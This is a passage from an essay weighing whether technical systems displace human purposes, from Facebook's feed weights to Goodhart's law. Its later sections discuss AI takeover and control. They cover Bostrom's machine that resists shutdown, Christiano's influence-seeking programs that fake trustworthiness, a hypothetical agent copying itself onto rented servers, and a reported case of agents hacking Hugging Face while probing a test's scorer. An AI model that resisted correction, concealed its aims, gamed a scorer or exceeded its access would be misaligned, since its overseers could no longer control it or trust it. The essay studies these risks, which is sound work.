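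Teletel's planners had assumed that people wanted data, but users turned to messaging instead. This is a good case of human ends redirecting a large technical system, though the conditions were favourable. Newspaper publishers had fought to stop the state from controlling what appeared on the network, and after the socialists won the 1981 election, anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer to it. Messaging also earned money, which the services and the telephone company shared. The case is weaker evidence that users can redirect a system when what they want would cost its owner money.

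### Whose ends a machine serves

Critics of power agree that technology can displace people's purposes, but say it replaces them with the purposes of other people, usually owners or states.

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes how Cyrus McCormick's company, which made reaping machines in Chicago, spent an estimated $500,000 on new metal-moulding machines in the mid-1880s. The machines made worse castings than the old process at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, so McCormick was able to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organised a union. The machines had done what McCormick wanted, though the purchase would have looked like a blunder to anyone who assumed that firms always choose the efficient method.

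Winner's other example, the mechanical tomato harvester, is harder to classify. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, and bred tougher and less tasty tomatoes to survive it. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and it saved them about $5 to $7 a ton. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner says that nobody plotted to ruin small farmers, but that agricultural research had favoured large farms for decades. So the harvester served some people's ends at the expense of others'.

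Feenberg's general explanation for such cases relies on what he calls operational autonomy, a manager's freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people they affect. In *Critical Constructivism*, he argues that managers with this freedom tend to choose designs that preserve it. Workers or neighbours might prefer another design that would also work, perhaps a less polluting one, but nobody asks them. He thinks schools have moved in this direction. Teachers used to have a recognised say in whether a school was educating its pupils properly. Once test scores define success, administrators can use them to manage the school and no longer need the teachers' judgement.

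Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Google at first used records of searches mainly to improve its search engine. After the stock market turned against internet companies in 2000, Google's investors wanted profits, and the company began using the records to predict which advertisements each person would click. Zuboff uses the term "behavioural surplus" for the data a company collects beyond what it needs to improve its service.

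A company that sells predictions has a reason to make them come true. Zuboff's example is the 2016 mobile game *Pokémon Go*, in which players walk around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses that wanted customers, including McDonald's in Japan, paid to have their premises serve as places in the game, and some paid according to how many players turned up. Zuboff argues that nothing about phones or maps required this arrangement, and that companies that call it inevitable are hiding a business decision. According to *The Internet in Question*, the sociologist Christian Fuchs adds that Facebook users also produce, without pay, the posts that attract the audience the company sells to advertisers.

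Zuboff gives better evidence of what companies intended than of how well they succeeded. A player who buys a hamburger on the way to catch a monster has not necessarily lost any purpose of her own. But Zuboff's main point holds even if the influence is weak, because it concerns who decided what the system was for.

### Facebook's change of objective in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal of the teams that ran its news feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with friends is better for people than passively watching videos, and expected users to spend less time on the site. Later that month he said that recent changes had already reduced the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes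 for each of Facebook's approximately 1.4 billion daily users.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook's staff had given a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. With those weights, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a political post with 20 likes and 10 long, furious comments would score 320. Employees warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change.

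Managers also adjusted the system afterwards. The Washington Post reported that they reduced the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. But according to the Journal, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend another proposed correction if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was now measuring.

Zuckerberg chose the objective, accepted a loss of viewing time and could change his mind, so it would be strange to describe this as a machine setting its own ends. A couple of billion users had no vote. The Journal also reported that staff had been worried about a decline in comments and posts, so the change served the company's interests as well as its stated ideals. Still, Zuckerberg apparently hadn't wanted angrier politics. He had much more control over the objective than over its results, and once his staff were judging their work by that objective,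 some corrections became harder to accept.

### Handing over the work

The argument from delegation is more optimistic. The viewer with the squeaking brakes doesn't want to look through millions of videos, or to understand and supervise the search. She lets the platform search for her, just as she lets a bakery make her bread, and has more time for her friend.

Markets are the standard example. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined tin becoming scarcer because a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to another metal. Hardly any of them know what happened, and nobody tells them what to do. A market is therefore an autonomous process in the sense used here, yet its users can get what they want. If Hayek is right, a critic of such a process has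 to show that it has stopped serving people's ends, as well as that nobody directs it.

Economists have a way of finding out what those ends are without relying on what people say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from choices, an approach now known as revealed preference. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed that she prefers the first. She contradicts herself if she later buys the other when she could have had the first. In symbols, let x₁ be what she buys at prices p₁, and x₂ a different basket that she buys at prices p₂. Samuelson's condition is

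if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, then p₂·x₂ < p₂·x₁

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Suppose that in one week films cost £1 and football matches £2, and she buys two films and four matches for £10. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys four films and two matches, also for £10. Either week's basket would have cost only £8 in the other week. She could have had both baskets both times and chose differently, so her choices reveal no consistent preference.

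Most people's purchases don't look as erratic as this. On this argument, if hundreds of millions of people return to a free platform every day when they could do something else, they must think it worth their time. A philosopher who replies that they don't *really* want it claims to know their minds better than they do. This is a serious objection to anyone who would protect people from their own choices.

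The condition doesn't settle the matter, because it tests only whether choices are consistent. Someone whose tastes had changed to fit the platform before the first week would pass. The method also compares only the options on offer. In Scott Alexander's lake example, an owner who switches off his filter reveals that he prefers $999 to $700, but not that he prefers a poisoned lake to a clean one, because no choice of his could bring about either. People also sometimes regret what they chose. Researchers can ask platform users what they value and test whether they get it, which is better evidence than economists' inferences from choices or philosophers' suspicions about them.

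The argument from delegation is therefore strongest where people can judge the result and easily go elsewhere, as customers do when a baker's bread is stale. The argument is weaker for services such as schools and news feeds, which partly shape the judgement people use to assess them.

### Jedlička on societies that fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has applied the case for human choice to recent forecasts about AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises two of them. One is Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. The other is by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many moderate harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička welcomes the attention both accounts pay to economics, politics and culture, but he thinks they are still largely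 deterministic because the people in them behave like onlookers.

His first complaint is that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse. The shortage of translators that Kulveit and colleagues describe shows why this would matter. Suppose AI takes over 10 per cent of translation, the shortage leads employers to automate another 5 per cent, and so on, with each round half the size of the one before. The total is

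10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 per cent

If each round also provokes complaints, strikes and new rules that undo three-tenths of it, each round is only a fifth as large as the one before, and the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 per cent. Jedlička is right that leaving out the resistance would make the forecast too gloomy, but the result depends on how strong the two effects are, and he doesn't estimate either.

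He also says the scenarios leave out interpretation, meaning how people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may turn against it even if bad management was the cause. He expects beliefs about AI to have unusually large effects because experts disagree publicly about where it is going, and many people already see it as either the saviour or the destroyer of civilisation.

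Beliefs can then lead people to mobilise. Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising because many are highly skilled. He also expects them to face opposition. People whose wages depend on the AI industry might join its owners in defending it against those who have lost their jobs or independence, and the conflict could become violent.

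The same division might appear in private life. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. People with such attachments might campaign for AI. Others might find the same machines controlling and rebel, since psychologists have found that people who think they are losing a freedom often try to get it back.

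Finally, he expects countries to diverge. The United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures, the European Union has stricter laws and a tradition of protecting workers, and in China the Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. Early decisions can also last. An 1846 British law set the track width for new railways, and countries may make similar choices about AI that become expensive to undo. He therefore doubts that one slow decline would spread worldwide.

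Jedlička's own idea is the "social singularity". A singularity usually means the point at which AI improves so fast that life changes beyond recognition. A social singularity is a break in how society behaves because people *expect* that point, and it could come first. If people stopped developing AI because of this expectation, the prediction would be self-defeating.

Some of this is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why people would lose leverage as machines took over their work. Jedlička's historical examples all come from times when employers needed large numbers of people. Even then, the Luddites lost after the government sent in thousands of troops. Divergence between countries can also add to competition, because faster-growing systems can outgrow slower ones.

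The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If people mobilise while their work is still needed, they may get rules that last, but if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may have nothing to bargain with. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupts them, that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that societies which have escaped technological traps before may not be so lucky with AI. He has shown that a smooth decline is only one of several possible futures, which is a reason for less confidence in the forecast, but he hasn't shown that human ends do better in the others.

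### Winner's answer to the constructivists

Winner accepted in 1980 that it was naive to study the effects of a machine without asking who had wanted it. But he thought some social scientists had taken this idea too far and concluded that the machine itself hardly mattered. He returned to the subject in 1993 in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*. The "black box" is a technology that people use without looking inside, and researchers such as Pinch and Bijker had promised to open it.

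Winner's main objection was that constructivists explained how a design came to be adopted but showed almost no interest in how it then affected people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. The Californian farmworkers had no part in designing the tomato harvester, so a historian who studied only the people who argued over its design could miss those it affected most. He also complained that constructivists looked only at the immediate disputes, and so ruled out in advance the possibility that something deeper was limiting all the participants.

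Even if the bicycle study is right, these objections show that it can't refute the claim about displaced ends, which is mostly about what happens after a technology is established. Winner had written that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because money, equipment and habits soon build up around it. The bicycle story covers the two decades when manufacturers were still experimenting, and the Minitel story covers a network's first few years. Winner's favourite examples are power companies and space agencies that were already huge. Both sides may have described their cases correctly but generalised from different stages of a technology's development.

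How much choice historians find also depends on the scale of their study, since Dafoe's argument allows for local choice within limits set by competition. Those who study one workshop in detail will find plenty of choice, while those who study industrialisation will find that countries came to resemble each other. Feenberg accepts the resemblance but doesn't think modern technology requires it. He argues that the Soviet Union ended up with factories and managers much like those in the West because it copied machines and methods that capitalist owners had designed to control their workers. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing with an example of a large industrial country that developed its own technology and ended up with quite different factories and managers.

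### Owners who have to maximise

Competition also gives the defenders of autonomous technology a reply to Zuboff. Perhaps Google's managers chose to exploit their users' data, but if they had refused, their investors might have replaced them or another company might have taken their advertisers. Feenberg finds this idea in Marx, who thought that the market forces capitalists to act in a certain way or go out of business, whether or not they are greedy. Such an owner sets the objective only in name, because he would lose his business if he chose a different one.

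Whether an owner is in that position varies from case to case. Craigslist, the American classified advertising website, charges for only a few kinds of listing, and in 2006 its chief executive told Wall Street analysts that it wasn't interested in maximising profit. It survived on that policy for many years. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a scheme its two main owners had set up to protect the policy from eBay, a minority shareholder, after their deaths, but it left them in charge. Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Facebook, so its other shareholders can't dismiss him. He was able to give up 50 million hours a day in 2018, but we don't know whether he could have given up ten times as much. A manager without such protection has less freedom to forgo profit, and the owner of a small filling station may have almost none.

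Researchers could measure how free owners are to put other purposes ahead of profit by looking at how much profit firms have given up for those purposes, for how long, and what happened to the firms. If most owners could give up a tenth of their profits for decades, Zuboff would be right to hold them responsible for the purposes their systems serve. If rivals usually displaced them within a year or two, putting better people in charge would change little.

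### What people mean by control

Several of the other disagreements are also about facts, such as whether users can still redirect a system once it is established and whether people will organise before they lose their leverage. Evidence could in principle persuade either side.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because the two sides mean different things by "control". Suppose a woman lets a computer program invest her savings. She has never looked at what it buys, but she is happy with the returns and can withdraw her money whenever she likes. A defender of delegation will say she controls her savings, because they serve her purposes and she can stop the arrangement. Feenberg would probably say she doesn't, or not fully, because she has no part in deciding how the program works.

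Even in the defender's sense, however, she has control only if she can withdraw in practice. She can't if the program charges a ruinous fee or if every other way of saving uses the same program. Similarly, whether Zuckerberg controlled Facebook depends on whether control means choosing the objective, which he clearly did, or getting the results he intended, which he clearly didn't. People who disagree about whether he was in control may therefore agree about everything that happened.

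## The premises, and the difference from losing control of advanced AI

The thinkers who believe that technology displaces human ends disagree about the cause, but their arguments have a common structure. It consists of five premises:

1. The systems that steer an activity pursue measured objectives.
2. Under pressure to improve the figures, these objectives come apart from the ends they stand for.
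3. People's ends adapt to the systems and so stop being an independent check on them.
4. Competition and dependence keep the systems running even though people object.
5. The result is a loss by some standard that the process did not itself produce.

Suppose a town council judges its bus company by the share of buses that run on time. Late drivers discover that they can catch up by driving past people waiting at stops, so punctuality improves but more passengers miss their buses. Complaints would normally lead the council to fix this, but they might stop because people have come to think that a good bus service is a punctual one. Or they might have no effect because the council can't run any buses without a central government grant that depends on the punctuality figure. Someone who then says that the town is worse off can't use the punctuality figures as evidence, because they look excellent.

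Adaptation and persistence can partly substitute for each other. A system that everyone has come to like needs no protection from objections, and one that nobody can change will continue even if people's wishes stay the same. The claim therefore needs measured objectives, divergence, a loss, and either adaptation or persistence. But the loss is harder to prove if the argument relies on adaptation alone. If the townspeople still want buses to stop for them, a critic can use their own complaint as the standard, but if they now care only about punctuality, the critic has to find another one.

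She could appeal to what people wanted before, but earlier wishes aren't always better, as when someone has given up smoking. She could ask what people would say if they learned how their wishes had changed, though the answer may depend on who explains it to them. Kulveit and colleagues face this difficulty with culture, which shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. They point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, but think one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That seems right for hunger and disease, which hurt people whatever they believe, but it helps less when people are comfortable and have lost only their influence over decisions.

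The versions of the claim rely on the premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Ellul and Winner | Harari | Kulveit and colleagues | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured objectives | Needed, because efficiency requires a measured output | Needed, because algorithms have to score people and choices | Helpful, but competition can work without a stated objective | Human ends may still lose out to whatever grows fastest |
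| Divergence | Needed | Needed only once firms and states have no use for people | Needed | Systems that nobody directs go on serving people, as markets can |
| Adaptation | Needed, especially for Winner's reverse adaptation | Needed, because people have to defer to the algorithms | Not needed, but would make matters worse | People keep objecting, so everything depends on persistence |
| Persistence | Needed | Less important, because people hand over decisions willingly | Needed more than any other | People who object can change the systems |
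| Loss | Needed | Needed for a warning, though a dataist would deny it | Needed | A great change, but not clearly a bad one |

### A machine that resists correction

Fears of losing control of AI usually concern a particular machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines able to learn from experience might come to defy people, who would then struggle to regain control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard version of the argument, and Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023) summarises it.

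A superintelligence would greatly outperform people in nearly every field. Bostrom thinks one is possible because evolution has already produced general intelligence in humans, and because computers calculate and communicate faster than people. A superintelligence might have goals its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the planet into a paperclip factory. The machine could also outwit anyone who tried to stop it, and would have a reason to, because being switched off would prevent it from making paperclips.

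None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that staying in operation and gaining resources can be useful for many goals. They add that a capable system won't necessarily seek power, because this depends on the system and its constraints. The argument therefore has three premises: a capable agent, unintended goals and resistance to correction. Without that resistance, a machine with the wrong goals is a faulty product that engineers can repair.

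The claim that technical systems could displace human ends doesn't assume that any of them is an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions in order to reach a goal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives, without any deliberate action by an AI system. The officials Merton described lost sight of their purpose even though they had no technology more advanced than paper files.

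The milder versions of displacement need less capable machines than losing control of advanced AI does, and Kulveit and colleagues say that no single great advance is necessary. But the permanent version they fear requires machines that can replace people in almost every role, including companionship, because people whose work is still necessary keep some leverage. The total ability required may be much the same in both arguments, though in theirs it can be spread across thousands of programs, none of which could outwit anybody.

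In scenarios where people lose control of advanced AI, the takeover usually happens quickly, while the displacement of human purposes usually takes years or decades. But a machine could also gain influence gradually, and displacement can happen quickly, since a company can change what billions of people see by altering one formula.

The warning signs differ more sharply. A system that escapes control is likely to cause incidents that investigators can examine. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Displacement would show up in trends, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of GDP goes to AI, as a category separate from labour and capital, and how much popular content AI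 produces. But these figures would also rise if people were happily handing over work they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell useful help from lost influence as an open research question, and admit that for many social systems they have no outside reference point for measuring the difference.

The remedies differ for the same reason. If the danger is one machine, engineers can try to give it better goals, confine it or make sure they can switch it off. These measures do little good if every machine already does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing the revenue from AI to subsidise human participation in important industries, requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They are less sure about giving citizens more direct power over the state, because if AI had already shaped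 the culture, this might only pass the culture's faults on to the government.

### A tax system that works as intended

A machine could displace human purposes even if nobody has lost control of it. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country whose citizens broadly agree that they want less economic inequality. The government hands tax policy to an AI system that uses reinforcement learning, meaning it tries actions, observes how they affect a score and repeats the ones that improve it.

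Before the system starts, politicians choose the score, which might combine measures of income and wealth inequality. They also decide what the system may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and what data it can use. It would need records of individuals' income, wealth and behaviour, because national averages wouldn't show how different people respond. The system then tries different taxes on different groups, observes what they do, and keeps adjusting the policy.

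The choice of score can go wrong in a familiar way. One common measure, the Gini index, is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person out of a great many has everything. For n people with incomes x, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n² × average income)

If three people earn £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000, the index is about 0.37. If a new tax leads the richest to work half as much and earn £30,000, the index falls to about 0.22, although nobody is better off. Mökander and Schroeder say the designers would need a constraint to prevent this kind of levelling, perhaps one that protects the worst-off.

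Mökander and Schroeder see several problems even if the designers add the constraint and the system works. The system gives individual freedom no weight unless someone includes it in the score. People who think of tax as something they owe one another become subjects in a permanent experiment on how to collect it. The system also learns how to change their attitudes, and may use this knowledge to make them accept the policy. A system that shapes people's preferences is in practice shaping their ends, although science is supposed to supply only the means.

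According to Mökander and Schroeder, these problems don't depend on any malfunction or badly specified goal, and they will probably get worse as the systems improve. Their argument is only partly convincing. The citizens presumably wanted some freedom as well as equality, so a score that leaves freedom out is badly specified, and many AI safety researchers would call this an ordinary alignment failure. The influence on people's attitudes is harder to avoid with a better score, because every tax changes behaviour and nobody can say in advance which changes of attitude are acceptable.

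Even so, nobody has lost control of the system in Bostrom's sense. It optimises the score that politicians chose, and it stops if parliament tells it to. It would displace people's purposes if, after 20 years of small adjustments, hardly anyone wanted parliament to stop it. The thought experiment only has to show that displacement is possible without a machine that resists correction. It can't show that this would happen, and Mökander and Schroeder neither recommend the scheme nor expect a country to reach such a consensus.

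Tighter control could even make displacement worse. Audits and fairness rules help when a system is faulty, but they also make administration more calculable, which the sociologist Max Weber feared would trap people in an "iron cage". Mökander and Schroeder point out that inconsistent enforcement has so far protected people from their own laws. A tax inspector might overlook a late form from a man whose wife has just died, but an automated system would fine him unless someone had programmed an exception.

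On the other hand, politicians who wanted to use such a system would have to write down how much equality they were aiming for and what they would give up to get it. Voters could then contest that objective more easily than one that nobody remembers choosing, which counts against the idea that the system would displace human purposes.

### Losing control without displacement

Developers can also lose control of an AI without it displacing human purposes. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers in dozens of countries and pays the rent by doing small programming jobs. Its developers never intended this and can't find all the copies, so they have lost control of it. But schools, courts and hospitals go on as before, and the people who use them keep the same purposes.

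A machine that took over the world would displace human purposes, but not necessarily in the way the five premises describe. If a system inside one laboratory became vastly more capable within weeks and then seized power, people outside would have had no time to become dependent on it or to change what they wanted. We could learn almost nothing about the likelihood of such a takeover from evidence that people's tastes adapt to their news feeds.

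Evidence that people rely heavily on AI doesn't establish permanent displacement. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone arguing that people have been permanently disempowered has to explain why none of these would give them a realistic way to regain control.

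### How displacement could lead to loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a future that contains both dangers. He assumes that people have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

The first part of the essay is about the limits of trial and error. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a hundred messages and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't do this, because she can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour goals that are easy to measure. If a police force is judged by the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel, it can improve those figures by preventing crime, but also by hiding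 its failures and intimidating people who complain. He expects that with enough optimisation, the figures will eventually improve mainly through concealment and intimidation.

At first people notice such problems and repair the measures. As society grows more complicated, they have to automate the repairs too, which means giving another system an easily measured goal. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while. Christiano thinks people could legitimately argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

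This story relies on measured objectives, divergence and persistence, but the premise about adaptation leaves out part of it. Deception can also stop an end from having any effect without changing the end itself. A citizen who believes false crime figures still wants to be safe and would object if she knew the truth, but the truth never reaches her. Deception also makes the loss easier to prove, because a critic can appeal to what she wants now.

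The second part of the essay covers loss of control. Training searches through a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. Suppose one program aims only to do its job and another aims to gain influence. The second will also do the job well, because good work brings it more responsibility, so their scores won't show which is which. Testing for trustworthiness has the same weakness, since it rewards any program that *seems* trustworthy.

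Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, which suggests influence-seekers could be common. But training changes programs a little at a time, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any program is sophisticated enough to fake that behaviour.

The dependence that builds up in the first part makes the second more dangerous. Influence-seeking programs have reason to behave well while people could recover from a revolt, but recovery gets harder as people automate more of the police, the army and the government. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures, or military leaders might give an order and get no response. Christiano sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has completely broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the proxy.

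In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people would be unable to take back work they had delegated to billions of AI systems, because they would have no other way of getting it done and because the systems could stop them. The first reason is dependence, which people could reduce by, for example, continuing to train doctors and engineers, but that would help little against systems that could stop them.

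OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, so a measured objective seems to have led to the loss of control. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

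In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman objected that the world described in its first part would be unstable. He argued that if AI systems did roughly what people wanted, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo things like manipulation by news feeds that maximise clicks. People who no longer had the power to do that would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano accepted that the period before a takeover might last only about a year, but he had focused on it because it was the last time anyone could act.

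If Shulman is right, displacement by AI is a short stage on the way to something worse. His objection is convincing if the only problem is that people can't yet build systems that do what they want. But an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants won't undo a profitable news feed unless the owner wants it undone. The objection is also weak if users have come to like the feed, or if the first company to change it would lose its customers.

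### Is technology already out of control?

Drawing on his reading of Ellul, Heystee thinks that society already pursues efficiency instead of human ends, so what people fear from superintelligent AI has already happened. He criticises Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, an organisation that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, for placing the danger in the future. He also objects that they expect it to come from a particular machine, which someone might confine or switch off, whereas he thinks the drive for efficiency runs through the whole of society. His third objection is that they assume people can still choose how AI develops.

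Heystee's argument depends on what "out of control" means, but he uses the term in two senses. He first defines it as behaving counter to human interests or purposes, with no obvious way to subordinate the behaviour to them again. By the end, he calls technique out of control because it is "not subordinate to human purposes". A river isn't subordinate to human purposes either, but it usually waters the farmer's fields. To meet his first definition, Heystee would have to show that technique works *against* people's purposes.

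This is especially difficult because Heystee also says that technique is not "rogue". People would know that a rogue machine was frustrating them, whereas he says technique absorbs their interests, so that most of them contribute willingly. But if their interests now agree with technique, it isn't working against them. He could reply that it works against the purposes they would have chosen freely, but then he needs a way to tell which purposes those are. His claim that modern society leaves people little time for other ends and pushes those who live inefficiently to the margins would be useful evidence, but he gives no support for it.

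He also concedes in a footnote that if enough individuals resisted, they could change the direction of society in ways nobody can foresee. That may not be an *obvious* way to regain control, but it makes his conclusion much less bleak.

Bostrom could agree that nobody directs technology as a whole. His argument assumes only that engineers can still change or stop the particular machines they build, even if they have no influence over their industry. Heystee himself wrote in 2023 that no machine had yet defied people in a significant way. Bostrom also considered slower dangers. His 2002 classification of existential risks, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, includes the gradual erosion of humanity's core values by evolutionary development. The Center for AI Safety also considers more than rogue machines, since Heystee reports its view that the drive for efficiency will probably guide AI development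 even at the expense of safety.

Heystee's complaint about choice is more serious. Bostrom advises people to program AI very carefully, but this advice is useless if competition prevents them from following it. Heystee relies on Ellul's claim that the atomic bomb had to come before nuclear power, which is doubtful because the Chicago reactor of 1942 predates the bomb. Still, if companies and governments can't slow down or change course, people who see a dangerous machine coming won't be able to stop them from building it.

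## Whether measured objectives drift from human ends

The claim's second premise is that pressure to improve a figure tends to make it a worse guide to the end it stands for. The town council that judged its buses by punctuality, for example, ended up with drivers who left passengers standing at the stop. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes it as the correlation between a proxy and a system's purpose weakening as the system optimises the proxy.

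In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for, and a platform that ranks clips by watch time could suffer from all of them. Some clips get long viewing times partly by luck, so the clips at the top of the ranking are usually not as good as their figures suggest. Viewers who watch for forty minutes a day may be happier with the platform than those who watch for ten, but the pattern may not extend to people who watch for six hours. Satisfied viewers watch longer, but keeping people watching by starting the next clip automatically doesn't in itself satisfy them. Video makers who know the ranking rule can pad their clips. All but the first of these problems can leave viewers worse off as watch time rises.

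### Ten units of effort

Suppose the people who make videos for the platform have ten units of effort to divide between hooks, such as thumbnails and dramatic openings, and substance, such as a clear explanation. If they put x units into hooks and y into substance, the value to viewers is

value = √x + 2√y, where x + y = 10

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Hooks have some value, since people have to open a tutorial before it can help them repair a bicycle, but substance counts for twice as much. The platform measures only √x.

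| Hooks | Substance | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The best split for viewers is 2 and 8. A platform that maximises its measure ends up with 10 and 0, which raises the measure by 124 per cent but cuts the value to viewers by 55 per cent.

As hooks rise from 0 to 2, the measure and the value rise together, so an engineer who checked at that stage would conclude that the measure worked well. Compared with the ideal split, an even split raises the measure by 58 per cent and lowers the value to viewers by only 5 per cent. Moving the last two units causes nearly two-thirds of the total loss in value but brings less than a fifth of the total gain in the measure.

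### A general result about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that something similar happens under much more general conditions. They imagine a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so any possible state of the world s must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, and having more of any feature uses up more resources. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its objective, which either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

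If the robot reaches a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were not, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That needn't be a disaster, because the floor might be quite comfortable. The main theorem is about how bad things can get, and it requires the set

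{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

to be compact for every level of utility u. Loosely, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. One way to meet the condition is for the benefit of each feature, compared with the resources it uses, to shrink towards nothing as the feature grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation of any incomplete objective that rises with each feature it mentions will then eventually push utility below u, however low u is, provided a neglected feature can fall far enough. It makes no difference which features the designers choose or how the robot searches. They also prove the converse. Where the condition fails, there is some incomplete objective that the robot can pursue as far as possible while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

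"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If none can be negative, the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops at 29 per cent only because values can't fall below zero. Video quality has a fairly high floor, since a dull video wastes an evening at most, but trust between political opponents or the supply of clean water can fall much further.

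### When the result fails

The theorem assumes that more of one feature leaves fewer resources for the rest, but one change can sometimes serve several ends. A creator who buys a better microphone may gain watch time and also make her repair tutorials easier to follow. Revenue from success on the measured objective can also fund more of everything. In the ten-unit example, if an even split earned enough to raise total effort from 10 units to just over 11, viewers would be as well off as with the ideal split of 10. If all effort went to hooks, the total would have to reach 50 to match that.

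An objective can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. If the platform measured √x + √y, it would give substance half its proper weight, but its makers would choose an even split and viewers would lose only 5 per cent. In this example, leaving something out does far more damage than weighing it badly.

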